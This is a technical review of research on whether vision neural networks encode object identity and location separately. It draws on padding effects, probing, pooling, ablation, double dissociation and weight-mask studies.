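The first and last pixels are also multiplied by different weights, the first by f[0], f[1] and f[2], and the last by f[−2], f[−1] and f[0]. A filter whose only non-zero weight is f[−2] = 1, for example, shifts the image two pixels to the left. If the image's only bright pixel is at the far left, the shift pushes it out of the feature map, and the map's maximum is 0. If the bright pixel is at the far right, it stays in the map, and the maximum is 1. The pooled value therefore reveals the pixel's location. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with one such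 layer, a single 5 × 5 filter and global max pooling, to tell whether a patch was at the top left or bottom right of an image. It did so perfectly, although the patch was identical in both places.

A single small filter can exploit border effects only at the outermost pixels. In a deep network, each layer receives feature maps that the previous layer has already altered near the border, so these effects spread inwards. To measure how far, the researchers shrank 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, to 56 × 56 pixels. They placed each at the top left or bottom right of a black square and added black borders of increasing width. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations with a 128-pixel border, whereas no pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image is more than 112 pixels from the edge. BagNet-33, whose units each depend on a region of only 33 × 33 pixels, could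 not distinguish the locations far from the border.

The same experiment included networks with frozen weights, where only the final classifier learned the task. Networks with random weights distinguished the locations only fairly close to the border, while those with weights trained on ImageNet could do so further from it. The architecture thus provides some location information, and learning to classify objects makes it available further from the border.

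### Grid position and object location

Researchers can also measure how well a network's activations reveal a cell's place on the feature map. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They trained a small readout on the frozen activations to produce a map whose values rise steadily from left to right. The readout was a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding, so it applied the same weights everywhere and could not supply position itself. On new photographs, the rank correlation between its output and the correct map was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. The same readout applied to the image's pixels scored 0.012.

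Position became easier to read in deeper layers. When the readout used one of VGG16's five blocks at a time, the correlation rose from 0.101 for the first block to 0.657 for the last. Deeper blocks have more channels, which helps a readout, but this can't explain the whole rise, since the fourth and fifth blocks have the same number and the correlation still rose from 0.610 to 0.657 between them. Removing the zero padding from the trained VGG16 cut the correlation for all blocks together from 0.742 to 0.381. With raw pixels as input, adding two pixels of padding to the readout raised the correlation from 0.012 to 0.397.

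These results concern position on the grid, which is the same in every image and corresponds to token position in a transformer. The correlation for ResNet-152 was even higher on plain black images (0.987) and plain white ones (0.994), which contain no object to locate. Islam and colleagues call their method a randomization test because the target map has no relation to the image's content. It resembles a shuffled-label control but is weaker, since all images share one target. They compared the networks with raw pixels rather than untrained networks, so their baseline doesn't separate the effects of training and architecture.

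The readout's largest errors for ResNet-152 fell on objects such as a face, a cat and a vase. Islam and colleagues take this to suggest that the network encodes "what" and "where" jointly. The errors do show that the readout had not found a weighted sum free of object content, but a readout with more training or a different form might find one.

*Position, Padding and Predictions*, by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), reported that zero padding gives a network more position information than other common kinds of padding, and that a network without padding cannot encode position. Kayhan and van Gemert, however, rank convolution without padding as the most sensitive to location. These findings are compatible because the first concerns a cell's position in the grid and the second concerns an object's location in the image. Without padding, every cell of a feature map results from the same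 calculation on the pixels beneath it, so on a blank image all the cells are equal and no readout can tell them apart. But pixels near the edge are still multiplied by fewer weights than pixels in the middle. With a five-weight filter, the first pixel is multiplied by one weight without padding and by three with zero padding. The pooled response can therefore depend on an object's location even when the feature map carries no information about grid position.

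### Location after global pooling

Once global pooling has removed the grid, any remaining location information must be in the pattern of values across channels. Suppose one channel responds to objects near the left border and another to objects near the right. After averaging, the first channel has the higher value if the object was near the left border, and the second has the higher value if it was near the right.

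Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether a network can learn such a code. They placed small photographs from ten categories in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 that ended in global average pooling to report the cell. A second version shuffled the channels at random after pooling and passed them to a final linear layer. They also trained both versions to name the object. With zero padding, the percentages of correct answers were:

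| Task | Possible answers | Channels in order | Channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, 3 × 3 grid | 9 | 100 | 78.8 |
| Location, 5 × 5 grid | 25 | 100 | 37.8 |
| Location, 7 × 7 grid | 49 | 100 | 21.4 |
| Category, 3 × 3 grid | 10 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| Category, 5 × 5 grid | 10 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| Category, 7 × 7 grid | 10 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

The networks reached perfect accuracy when the channels were in order, which shows that location information can remain after pooling. They also did so with two other kinds of padding, so this accuracy doesn't require zeros at the border.

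Islam and colleagues also conclude that location depends mainly on the order of the channels, while identity does not. But the number of possible locations grows with the grid, while the number of categories stays at ten. Only the 3 × 3 grid has nearly as many locations as categories, and there the shuffled network was right more often about location than about category, although shuffling reduced accuracy more for location (21.2 points) than for category (9.0). Training also differed, with 20 passes through the data for location and 100 for category. A shuffled network can still use quantities that don't depend on order, such as the sum of all channels. It could learn to represent ten categories as ten levels of that sum, but 49 levels for 49 locations would be harder to tell apart. The results may therefore reflect the number of possible answers as much as any difference in how the network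 codes identity and location.

These networks had learned to report location. To find out what ordinary classifiers retain, the researchers froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and added a layer that computed a score for each location at every cell of the feature map, then averaged the scores. Averaging weighted sums gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the averages:

mean(Wz + b) = W · mean(z) + b

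where z holds the channel activations at one cell. The added layer was thus a linear probe on the pooled activations. It could recover where the picture lay, while a version with shuffled channels failed. In this experiment, unlike the grid-position test of 2020, the target was object location. The black background made the task unusually easy, however, since nothing else in the image could produce a response.

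### When the output depends on location

Being able to read location from a network's layers does not show that the network uses it. Kayhan and van Gemert devised a task in which small networks clearly did. The networks had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom, so height in the image predicted the answer even though the task had nothing to do with it. One set of test images kept this arrangement, and another reversed it.

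| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Circular padding wraps the image around, and full convolution adds enough padding for every filter weight to be applied to every pixel. Both remove the effect of the border, and networks using either one did equally well on both test sets. With ordinary zero padding, accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. These networks classified the relation between two objects largely by the objects' location. This evidence is more direct than any probe could provide, because the researchers changed the location and the networks' outputs changed with it.

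The correlation in these images was perfect, which is rare in photographs, but location still has some effect on ordinary classifiers. Full convolution raised ResNet-34's accuracy on shifted ImageNet photographs from 82.06% to 85.66%. It also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 26.4% to 31.1% when there were only 50 training images per category, but networks with and without it performed similarly when training data was plentiful. Islam and colleagues argue in their padding study that location information helps with semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a category to every pixel, but can hurt texture recognition.

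In the pooling study, Islam and colleagues used ablation to test how much DeepLabv3, a segmentation network trained on street scenes, depends on channels that carry location. They ran each image through the network once normally and once mirrored left to right. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much the pooled activation changed, assuming that mirroring changes where things are but not what they are. Setting the highest-ranked channels to zero hurt segmentation more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels. The scores below measure how well predicted regions overlap with the correct ones.

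| Channels set to zero | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

The researchers also used a variant of the ranking to find channels that respond to pedestrians on one side of the street. Zeroing the top ten left-side channels lowered the score on the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while zeroing the top ten right-side channels lowered it by 0.08. Zeroing the right-side channels had a moderate but consistent effect on the right half. Results were similar for pedestrian detectors. Zeroing 100 high-ranked channels in Faster R-CNN raised its error score by 4.02 points, compared with 1.58 for random channels, but the difference was much smaller in another detector.

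These networks evidently depend on the channels that the ranking picked out, but those channels may not carry only location. A mirrored car faces the other way, so a channel that responds to pose would also rank highly. The researchers repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and got a similar pattern, but this doesn't rule out pose, because mirroring every filter has nearly the same effect on a channel's average as mirroring the image. Segmentation also requires both identity and location in every answer, so a lower score could come from errors in either or both. Showing a double dissociation would require a separate measure of each.

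### Networks that learned only a spatial task

The experiments so far mostly looked for location in networks trained on identity. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, compared networks that differed only in what they had to report. Using a 3D graphics engine, the researchers made 1.3 million images, each showing one object in a random position and pose against a random background. The objects came from 548 models in 117 categories. Because the engine recorded every setting, each image had exact labels for

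- distance from the camera
- "translation", meaning the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the object's centre
- rotation, described by three angles
- the object's category and the specific model.

The researchers trained ResNets from scratch on one or several of these targets, using squared error for the spatial targets and cross-entropy for category and model. Translation is the only spatial target that corresponds to object location as defined earlier. Its coordinates are in three-dimensional space, so they do not quite match position in the picture. Two objects at the same spot in the picture have different horizontal coordinates if one is further away.

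The researchers first used Brain-Score, a public platform, to compare the networks with recordings from the primate ventral stream. Brain-Score fits a linear readout from a network's activations to the recorded responses, then scores how well the readout predicts responses to new images. The best score is 1. The "brain" column in the table averages scores across four areas, from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) at the far end of the stream. The behaviour score measures how closely the network's categorisations match those of primates. The figures are for ResNet-50.

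| Training target | Outputs | Brain | IT alone | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.472 | 0.107 |
| Translation | 2 | 0.405 | 0.480 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.460 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.501 | 0.440 |
| All spatial and category targets | 674 | 0.411 | 0.506 | 0.413 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0.430 | 0.557 | 0.416 |
| None (untrained) | – | 0.238 | 0.246 | 0.020 |

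Training on distance alone gave 97% of the brain score from training on all targets. An untrained network already scored 0.238, so it is fairer to compare improvements over that baseline, and distance alone gave 93% of the improvement from training on all targets. The networks trained on spatial targets nevertheless had very low behaviour scores. Xie and colleagues point out that the behavioural test concerns categorisation, which favours networks trained on categories. Still, networks with nearly equal brain scores can differ a great deal in what they have learned to do.

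Equal scores could mean that the networks learned similar representations, or that the score is too coarse to distinguish them. To decide, the researchers measured similarity directly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks relate the same images to one another. For the first network, let K_ab be the dot product of its activations for images a and b, after subtracting each unit's average over all images. Let L_ab be the same quantity for the second network. Then

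CKA = Σ K_ab L_ab / √(Σ K_ab² · Σ L_ab²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. The result is 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities between images, up to a common scale, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

Xie and colleagues applied this to 2,000 new images and one layer from each of ResNet-18's four stages. Whatever their targets, the networks were very similar in the first three stages and began to diverge in the fourth. Rotation-trained networks diverged the most. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets were often at least as similar as networks with the same target but different random starting weights.

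This also helps explain the brain scores. Brain-Score uses the layer that best predicts each brain area's responses, and in most cases that layer came before the point where the networks diverged. The platform therefore mostly compared the networks at layers where they were alike.

### Variation in what the network need not report

Xie and colleagues proposed that a network trained only to report distance still retains information about category, even though the task doesn't require it, because the training images vary in category as well. They set out two competing predictions for what happens when the images vary more in a property the network doesn't have to report. The network might represent that property better, in which case a linear probe should decode it more accurately. Alternatively, the network might learn to ignore the property because the task doesn't require it, which should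 make the probe less accurate.

To test this, they trained networks on images with reduced variation and compared them with networks trained on the full set. One reduced set contained a single category. In another, the camera always pointed at the object's centre, so translation stayed close to zero. They then fitted linear probes to each layer's activations for 2,000 new images with the full range of variation, using five-fold cross-validation.

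Most results supported the first prediction. Networks trained to estimate distance, translation or rotation carried more category information in their intermediate layers when their training data included many categories. Networks trained to estimate distance or rotation carried more information about translation when translation had varied during training.

Networks trained to report category were the exception. Variation in translation made translation easier to decode from their intermediate layers but harder to decode from the last two, the pooling layer and the final fully connected layer. These last layers had become more invariant to location, which matches the second prediction. Probing a single layer could therefore support either prediction, depending on the layer chosen.

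A comparison with untrained networks tests whether architecture explains the decoding. Networks trained on spatial targets usually allowed much better category decoding than untrained ones, and in the early and middle layers they came close to networks trained on category. However, the probes were not tested on new objects, since their training and test images showed the same set of 3D models. The effect of variation may also have another cause. A network trained on images of one category was tested on 116 unfamiliar ones, so its features may have worked poorly on those images in general, and not just for category.

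Learning to report where an object is teaches a network a surprising amount about what it is. As Xie and colleagues note, rotation has an obvious link to category, because an object's rotation depends on which side counts as its front, and that differs from object to object. They consider the link between translation and category less intuitive. Part of the explanation may be that they use three-dimensional coordinates. To compute how far to the side an object is, a network must take its distance into account, and judging distance from apparent size is easier for a network that can tell a long thin object from a round one.

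### From similar networks to shared features

Xie and colleagues conclude that treating "what" and "where" as separate functions may be an oversimplification, and that learning one may inevitably lead to learning the other. They caution that the representations are similar but not identical, and that current measures may miss subtle differences between networks. They also consider variation in the images only a partial explanation, and the size and mechanism of its effect are still to be worked out. On private benchmarks, the spatially trained networks did significantly worse than category-trained ones on two of the five tests for IT, and better on one.

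Their results support the claim that the two tasks lead to similar intermediate layers. They don't establish that a network uses the same features for both tasks. One reason lies in CKA itself. Suppose one network has a unit for identity and a unit for location, with activations i and l, while another has the mixed units i + l and i − l. For two images with values i₁, l₁ and i₂, l₂, the first network's dot product is

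i₁i₂ + l₁l₂

and the second network's is

(i₁ + l₁)(i₂ + l₂) + (i₁ − l₁)(i₂ − l₂) = 2(i₁i₂ + l₁l₂)

The second is always twice the first, so CKA is exactly 1. The measure can't distinguish a network with fully specialised units from one in which every unit is mixed.

The comparison is also between networks, so it can't show whether a single network uses the same features for identity and location. If every network trained on these images learned one set of features for identity and another for location, whatever its target, the networks would all look alike and probes would find both variables in each. Yet a network trained on both tasks might use only the identity features for its category output and only the location features for its coordinate outputs. Xie and colleagues trained networks on all the targets together, but they measured how similar these were to the others, not which features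 each output relied on. Determining that would require removing features from a jointly trained network and testing both abilities.

### Whether the extra information helps

A related question is whether a network trained on a single task benefits from information about the other variable. Han and Sereno review their own simulations of this in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (2024). In an earlier study, *Modeling the Ventral and Dorsal Cortical Visual Pathways Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), they trained two separate convolutional networks, one to identify an object and the other to report its location and orientation. Each image showed one object made up of a T-shirt, trousers and a shoe, in normal or scrambled order, at one of nine locations and in one of four orientations.

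Linear and non-linear probes on the second-to-last layer recovered spatial information from the identity network and identity information from the spatial network. The two networks were not connected, so neither could have received this information from the other. The identity network retained more information about orientation than about location. The spatial network retained more about whether the whole object was scrambled than about whether its shoe was a sandal or a closed shoe.

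Han and Sereno explain this by how relevant the information is to each network's task. Knowing which way up an object is helps a network tell whether the parts are in the right order, while knowing the object's place in the image helps less. If the networks had merely failed to discard the other variable, there would be no particular reason for them to keep the relevant parts of it. The selective retention therefore makes it more plausible that the networks used the information, but the evidence is indirect. Orientation may be harder for a convolutional network to lose than location, because global pooling and similar operations remove location more readily.

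According to the abstract of the 2022 study, the retained information "may be necessary" for accurate recognition and localisation. *Modeling the Cortical Visual Pathways Using Artificial Neural Networks*, a master's thesis, reaches the same cautious conclusion for images of two objects, using orientation as the spatial variable. Decoding alone can't show that the information is necessary. A more direct test would be to remove location information from the identity network's activations and measure whether the network recognises objects less well.

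In later simulations, Han and Sereno joined an identity network and a location network, froze both, and trained common layers on top to report the identities and locations of several objects at once. The combined network trained faster and reached higher accuracy than a single pathway, and its advantage grew with the number of objects. This does not show that each pathway benefits from the information it retains about the other variable, because the common layers could have taken only identity from one pathway and only location from the other.

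The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the two-pathway network has fewer weights and so can be easier to train on a limited number of images. Both designs have the same number of neurons in each layer, but they differ in how many connections those neurons need. Between two fully connected layers, for example, two pathways with 100 neurons per layer need 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 weights, whereas a single pathway with 200 neurons per layer needs 40,000. In further simulations, which the researchers describe as preliminary, two pathways did better for any pair of attributes drawn from identity, location, orientation and brightness. The benefit of splitting these networks therefore doesn't seem to come from any special conflict between identity and location.

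## Ablating units and the test of double dissociation

Even if probes can decode an object's identity and location from the same layer, the network may use different units to judge each. If one network makes both judgements, researchers can test this by silencing some of its units, measuring both abilities, and then repeating the process with other units. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they choose the units and what they compare the damage with.

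### How the test works

Take a network that names the object in an image and also reports where it is. The test has five steps:

1. Silence each unit on its own and record how much the error rises on each task.
2. Rank the units twice, once by their effect on identity and once by their effect on location.
3. Silence the top fraction of the identity ranking, say a tenth of a layer, and measure both tasks on new images.
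4. Restore those units, silence the same fraction of the location ranking, and measure both tasks again.
5. Silence random sets of the same size, many times over, and measure both tasks.

The new images matter because some units rank highest by chance. If the damage were measured on the same images used to rank the units, those chance results would be mistaken for selectivity.

Silencing a unit usually means setting its activation to zero, but other methods can do more or less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that in convolutional networks that classify small photographs, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less harm than fixing them at their average values. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested language models and vision transformers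 and found that no method did the least damage in every case, though resampling activations usually did the most. A fair comparison therefore uses the same method for both rankings and for the random sets.

Comparison with random sets of units matters most when the ablation is large. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of language models, silencing the 0.5% of units most associated with a set of grammar tests lowered performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Silencing the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, but silencing random units lowered it by 12.72%, so most of the damage would have occurred whichever units the researchers had picked.

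Ranking units by the effect of silencing each one alone can also miss important units. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) silenced single units and pairs of units in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Silencing a pair did more harm than the sum of the effects of silencing each unit alone. If two units carry the same signal, silencing either one changes little, so both rank low even though the network needs one of them.

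### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two networks each name 90% of objects correctly and give the right location for 80%. In the first network, set A contains the units ranked highest for identity and set B those ranked highest for location. Sets C and D are the corresponding sets in the second network. A simple selectivity score compares the loss on the task that a set was ranked for with the loss on the other task:

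s = (d_own − d_other) / (d_own + d_other)

where each d is a loss in percentage points. If neither ability improves, the score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means equal losses.

| Units silenced | Ranked for | Identity | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 80% | – |
| Set A, first network | Identity | 50% | 76% | (40 − 4) / 44 = 0.82 |
| Set B, first network | Location | 87% | 44% | (36 − 3) / 39 = 0.85 |
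| Set C, second network | Identity | 60% | 77% | (30 − 3) / 33 = 0.82 |
| Set D, second network | Location | 58% | 76% | (4 − 32) / 36 = −0.78 |

Sets A and C have the same score, so a researcher who tested only the identity rankings would find both networks equally selective. Testing the location rankings as well shows how the networks differ. In the first network, removing set A lowers identity performance by 40 points and location performance by 4, while removing set B lowers them by 3 and 36. A difference in difficulty between the tasks doesn't explain these losses, because each removal mainly harms a different task. In the second network, removing either set harms identity more than location, and removing set D does slightly more damage to both tasks than removing set C. A single pool of shared units would produce this result if naming objects needed more of the pool than locating them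 did.

The scores also depend on how one measures the loss of accuracy. With ten equally common categories and four equally common locations, guessing would be right 10% of the time for category and 25% for location. Dividing each loss by the difference between baseline accuracy and guessing changes the scores for sets A and B to 0.75 and 0.89. The double dissociation remains, but small differences between scores mean little.

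*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports a real case that resembles the second network. Silencing each hidden unit in turn in a network that repeats words caused more errors on invented words than on real ones, and silencing one unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both. The paper calls the greater effect on invented words a single dissociation. This pattern would also occur if one set of units handled all words and invented words were harder.

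### Faces and objects in one network

The best-known double dissociation in a vision network is between face and object recognition. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained three networks with the VGG16 architecture, which has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. One learned to recognise 1,714 people from photographs of their faces, another to sort photographs into 423 object categories, and the third to do both. The networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other.

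In the network trained on both face and object recognition, the researchers ranked the filters of each convolutional layer by how much removing them harmed each task, then silenced the top 20% of each ranking. The early layers served both tasks. The tasks began to rely on different filters in the middle layers, and the separation was strongest in the last convolutional layer, where silencing the face filters harmed face recognition far more than object recognition, and silencing the object filters did the opposite. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *An optimized solution for face recognition* that they "didn't build anything face-ish" into the network.

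Networks that learned about food or cars alongside other objects also developed some segregation, but less than the network that learned faces. The amount of segregation therefore varies with the pair of visual tasks a network is trained on.

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, found that silencing face units in the last convolutional layer of the same network reduced face recognition from 92.54% to 30.45%, a loss of 62.1 points (the paper states 59.8). Silencing that layer's object units reduced object recognition from 52.34% to 21.19%. They don't report how each ablation affected the other task, so these figures alone aren't enough to calculate a selectivity score.

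Miao and Dobs mainly wanted to know whether a network needs these units. They retrained the damaged network on both tasks while keeping its original face and object units silent, and it fully recovered. Ablation had shown that the trained network relied on those units, but it could learn to do without them. The recovery doesn't refute Kanwisher's view that an optimised solution is segregated, because the retrained network may have developed new specialised units, though Miao and Dobs didn't identify any. To show that segregation is better than sharing, researchers would need to compare the network with one that performs both tasks but cannot segregate.

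Dobs and colleagues separated two "what" tasks, telling people apart and telling objects apart, neither of which requires a network to report a location. Their result shows that ordinary training can produce specialised units in a network without branches, but it does not show that identity and location end up in different units.

Another reason not to extend the result to identity and location is that the face and object tasks used different photographs. A filter that responds only to faces stays inactive for a picture of a chair, so silencing it can't affect how the network classifies the chair. But identity and location are both properties of every object in every image. A unit that serves only one of them would have to be active during both judgements yet influence only one output, which is harder to achieve.

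### Category and location in object detectors

Object detectors allow a closer test because they report both a category and a bounding box for each object. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) ablated parts of three detectors (DETR, DDETR and DINO) and scored the categories and boxes separately.

These networks have two main stages, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder exchanges information between parts of the image through self-attention. The decoder starts from a set of learned vectors called query embeddings, each of which can become one detected object. The queries exchange information with one another through self-attention and collect information about the image through cross-attention. For each query, the network then computes both a category and a box from the same vector, the query's final state.

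To score the boxes, the researchers used a measure called generalised intersection over union. If I is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, U is the total area they cover, and C is the area of the smallest rectangle containing both, the score is

I/U − (C − U)/C

A perfect box scores 1. Two unit squares in a row with a one-unit gap between them have I = 0, U = 2 and C = 3, so they score −1/3. A wider gap lowers the score. For categories, Hütten and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a network's answers that are right with the share of objects it finds. They calculated it after matching predicted boxes to real objects and excluding unmatched or invalid detections.

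They set random parts of the attention weights or the query embeddings to zero, repeating each ablation with 100 random selections. The undamaged DETR scored 70.35% on boxes and 85.17% on categories. With up to half of each component removed, the scores changed as follows:

| Damaged part of DETR | Box score | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −39 points | −29 points |
| Decoder cross-attention | −26 points | Stable until the largest ablation |
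| Query embeddings | Up to −9 points | Up to about −5 points |
| Decoder self-attention | Almost unchanged | Slightly higher |

Damage to cross-attention in the decoder could thus impair location while largely sparing identity. The same damage also lowered the box score in the other detectors, DDETR and DINO, while the category score was unaffected in DDETR and rose in DINO. Hütten and colleagues suggest that DINO's cross-attention prioritizes location.

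They report no ablation that markedly impaired identity while leaving location intact, so the results are a single dissociation, like those of the second invented network. The researchers also expected the box score to fall more than the classification score, because it directly measures errors in location. A slight shift in a box lowers its score even when the category is still right. Because the F1 score leaves out unmatched or invalid detections, some of the apparent improvement in classification could come from the network losing its worst detections.

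A component's name can be misleading about its function, as in DINO. Its designers gave each query a learned "content" part in addition to position information that depends on the image. Removing the content part changed the box score by only 0.03 points and raised the category score by 1.15. Hütten and colleagues conclude that the trained network no longer needs this part and that its function has moved to the encoder. The content part is therefore not the network's store of object identity.

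Random damage can't identify a small set of specialised units, because a random selection will rarely contain most of them. A stronger test would rank a detector's units by their effect on its identity and location scores, silence the top units in each ranking, and compare the results with silencing random sets. This test needs separate measures of identity and location, which neither Islam and colleagues' segmentation network nor Thompson and colleagues' counting network provides. The counting network needs glimpse locations to distinguish new items from ones it has already seen, and glimpse contents to distinguish the items it should count from those it should ignore, but losing either affects the same measure, the accuracy of the count.

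### Masks that select weights

A network may use separate weights for two tasks even when the tasks share units. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare units to wires that transmit information and say that the weights do the computing. They trained a network on all its tasks, froze its weights, and then learned which weights each task needs.

Every weight wᵢ gets a switch bᵢ that is either 0 or 1, so the network computes with wᵢbᵢ. Training adjusts a number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping the weight, which starts at 0.9. It minimises

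task error + α Σᵢ lᵢ

where α sets how strongly the second term pushes towards removing weights. A weight survives if removing it would raise the task error by more than this term would save. The surviving weights form the mask for the task. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and keeps all the others, which turns the method into an ablation.

In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra signal to select one. The masks for the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. This difference limits the most common measure of overlap, which divides the number of weights that both tasks use by the number that at least one task uses. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the overlap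 would be no more than 1/3.8, or about 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how performance changes when they apply or invert a mask.

In another experiment, networks had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, using separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The table shows results for a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
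|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those in the mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Those in the mask for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two instances of the same operation, so the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether operations share weights depends more on where their inputs enter and outputs leave the network than on how similar the operations are. Identity and location usually have separate output units, so if their weights dissociate, the reason may be the separate outputs rather than any difference between the two kinds of information.

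They also applied masks to image classifiers and found weights that served single categories. Removing the weights for one category sharply reduced accuracy on that category. Like the split between faces and objects, this separates one identity from another.

### Sparse connections

Later work has examined what makes the weights divide. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five calculations: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each calculation had its own outputs. During training, they added a penalty on the size of the weights, which for their main experiments was

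l Σᵢ |wᵢ|

This penalty drives many weights to zero, and l sets its strength. The researchers then silenced individual weights and, for each calculation, selected the quarter of the weights in each layer that affected it most.

They then reversed the usual ablation, keeping the weights selected for one calculation and silencing the rest. The remaining subnetwork still performed that calculation well but did worse on the others. This tests whether a set of weights is sufficient for a task, whereas removing the set tests whether it is necessary.

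Shi and colleagues also measured how concentrated each weight's influence was on a single calculation. Without the penalty, the median scores for the three hidden layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. With l = 5, the score for the deepest layer reached 0.883, while the first layer remained comparatively unspecialised. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without removing many, had much less effect. The results fit Bullinaria's finding that evolved networks split when he limited their connections. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* similarly reports that recurrent networks trained to classify human activities formed four modules under a penalty on wiring, and that silencing a module affected some activities far more than others.

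None of these tasks was to identify or locate an object. One of Shi and colleagues' task families used pictures of handwritten digits as input, but the task was still arithmetic. The study therefore identifies a condition under which separate weights tend to appear, but whether that condition would separate identity from location in a vision network remains untested.

### From double dissociation to modules

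Suppose a future experiment did find two sets of units with the effects of sets A and B. By the definition used so far, each set would be a module. The usual argument goes further and concludes that each set is dedicated to its task:

1. Removing set A harms identity and spares location, while removing set B harms location and spares identity.
2. If a task suffers when a set is missing, the intact network used that set for the task.
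3. If a task survives when a set is missing, the intact network did not use that set for the task.
4. The network therefore uses set A for identity but not location, and set B for location but not identity.
5. A set that the network uses for one task and not the other has that task as its function.
6. The network therefore has one part whose function is identity and another whose function is location.

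Redundancy is a problem for premise 3. A network might use set A for location but still locate objects without it, because other units carry the same information. Premise 2 has a different weakness, since silencing units can put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. That disturbance may cause the harm, so it matters whether the silenced units' activations are set to zero or to their average.

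The clearest counterexamples are to premise 5. David Plaut described one in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). His network read words by converting their spelling into a pattern of semantic features. Concrete words such as "chair" had more of these features than abstract words. A group of "clean-up" units moved imperfect patterns towards familiar meanings, which helped most with the richer meanings of concrete words. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning harmed abstract words more, whereas severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections but relied on them to different degrees, so no part of the network was dedicated to either kind.

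Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have different effects. A researcher who looks through many damaged networks may therefore find two that form a double dissociation by chance. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone likewise found in *Functional Localization and Double Dissociations* (2005) that damaged networks could show double dissociations without a separate module for each ability.

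Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the same reasoning to a machine whose workings engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated a chip from early home computers while it ran one of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They disabled its transistors one at a time, and some of these lesions stopped only one game. A transistor helps to perform a simple operation such as addition, and one game may depend on that operation in a way that the others don't, so a lesion study could wrongly suggest that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. In Csordás and colleagues' double addition, by contrast, the two sets of weights are separate and each serves only one task, but both perform the same operation.

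### Replies to the counterexamples

One reply accepts these examples but draws a narrower conclusion from double dissociations. *From Action to Cognition* argues that lesion studies have mainly helped identify the functional components of a mental ability, rather than specialised places in the brain. By this standard, Plaut's double dissociation did reveal that the route from spelling to meaning and the clean-up connections have different functions, but it would be a mistake to name these components after the two kinds of words. Likewise, a double dissociation in a vision network would show that identity and location rely on different components to different degrees. One component might detect fine texture and another might compare distant parts of the image, in which case neither would be dedicated to "what" or "where".

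Another reply is that experiments on artificial networks can avoid some weaknesses of studies on patients. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites work showing that single lesions can mislead about causes, even when they form a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have to work with the injuries patients happen to have, but a researcher studying a network can repeat every ablation on identical copies, train new networks from different starting weights, and report the full distribution of losses. This answers Plaut's worry about chance cases, but not the objection from the microprocessor, where repeating a lesion would give the same result.

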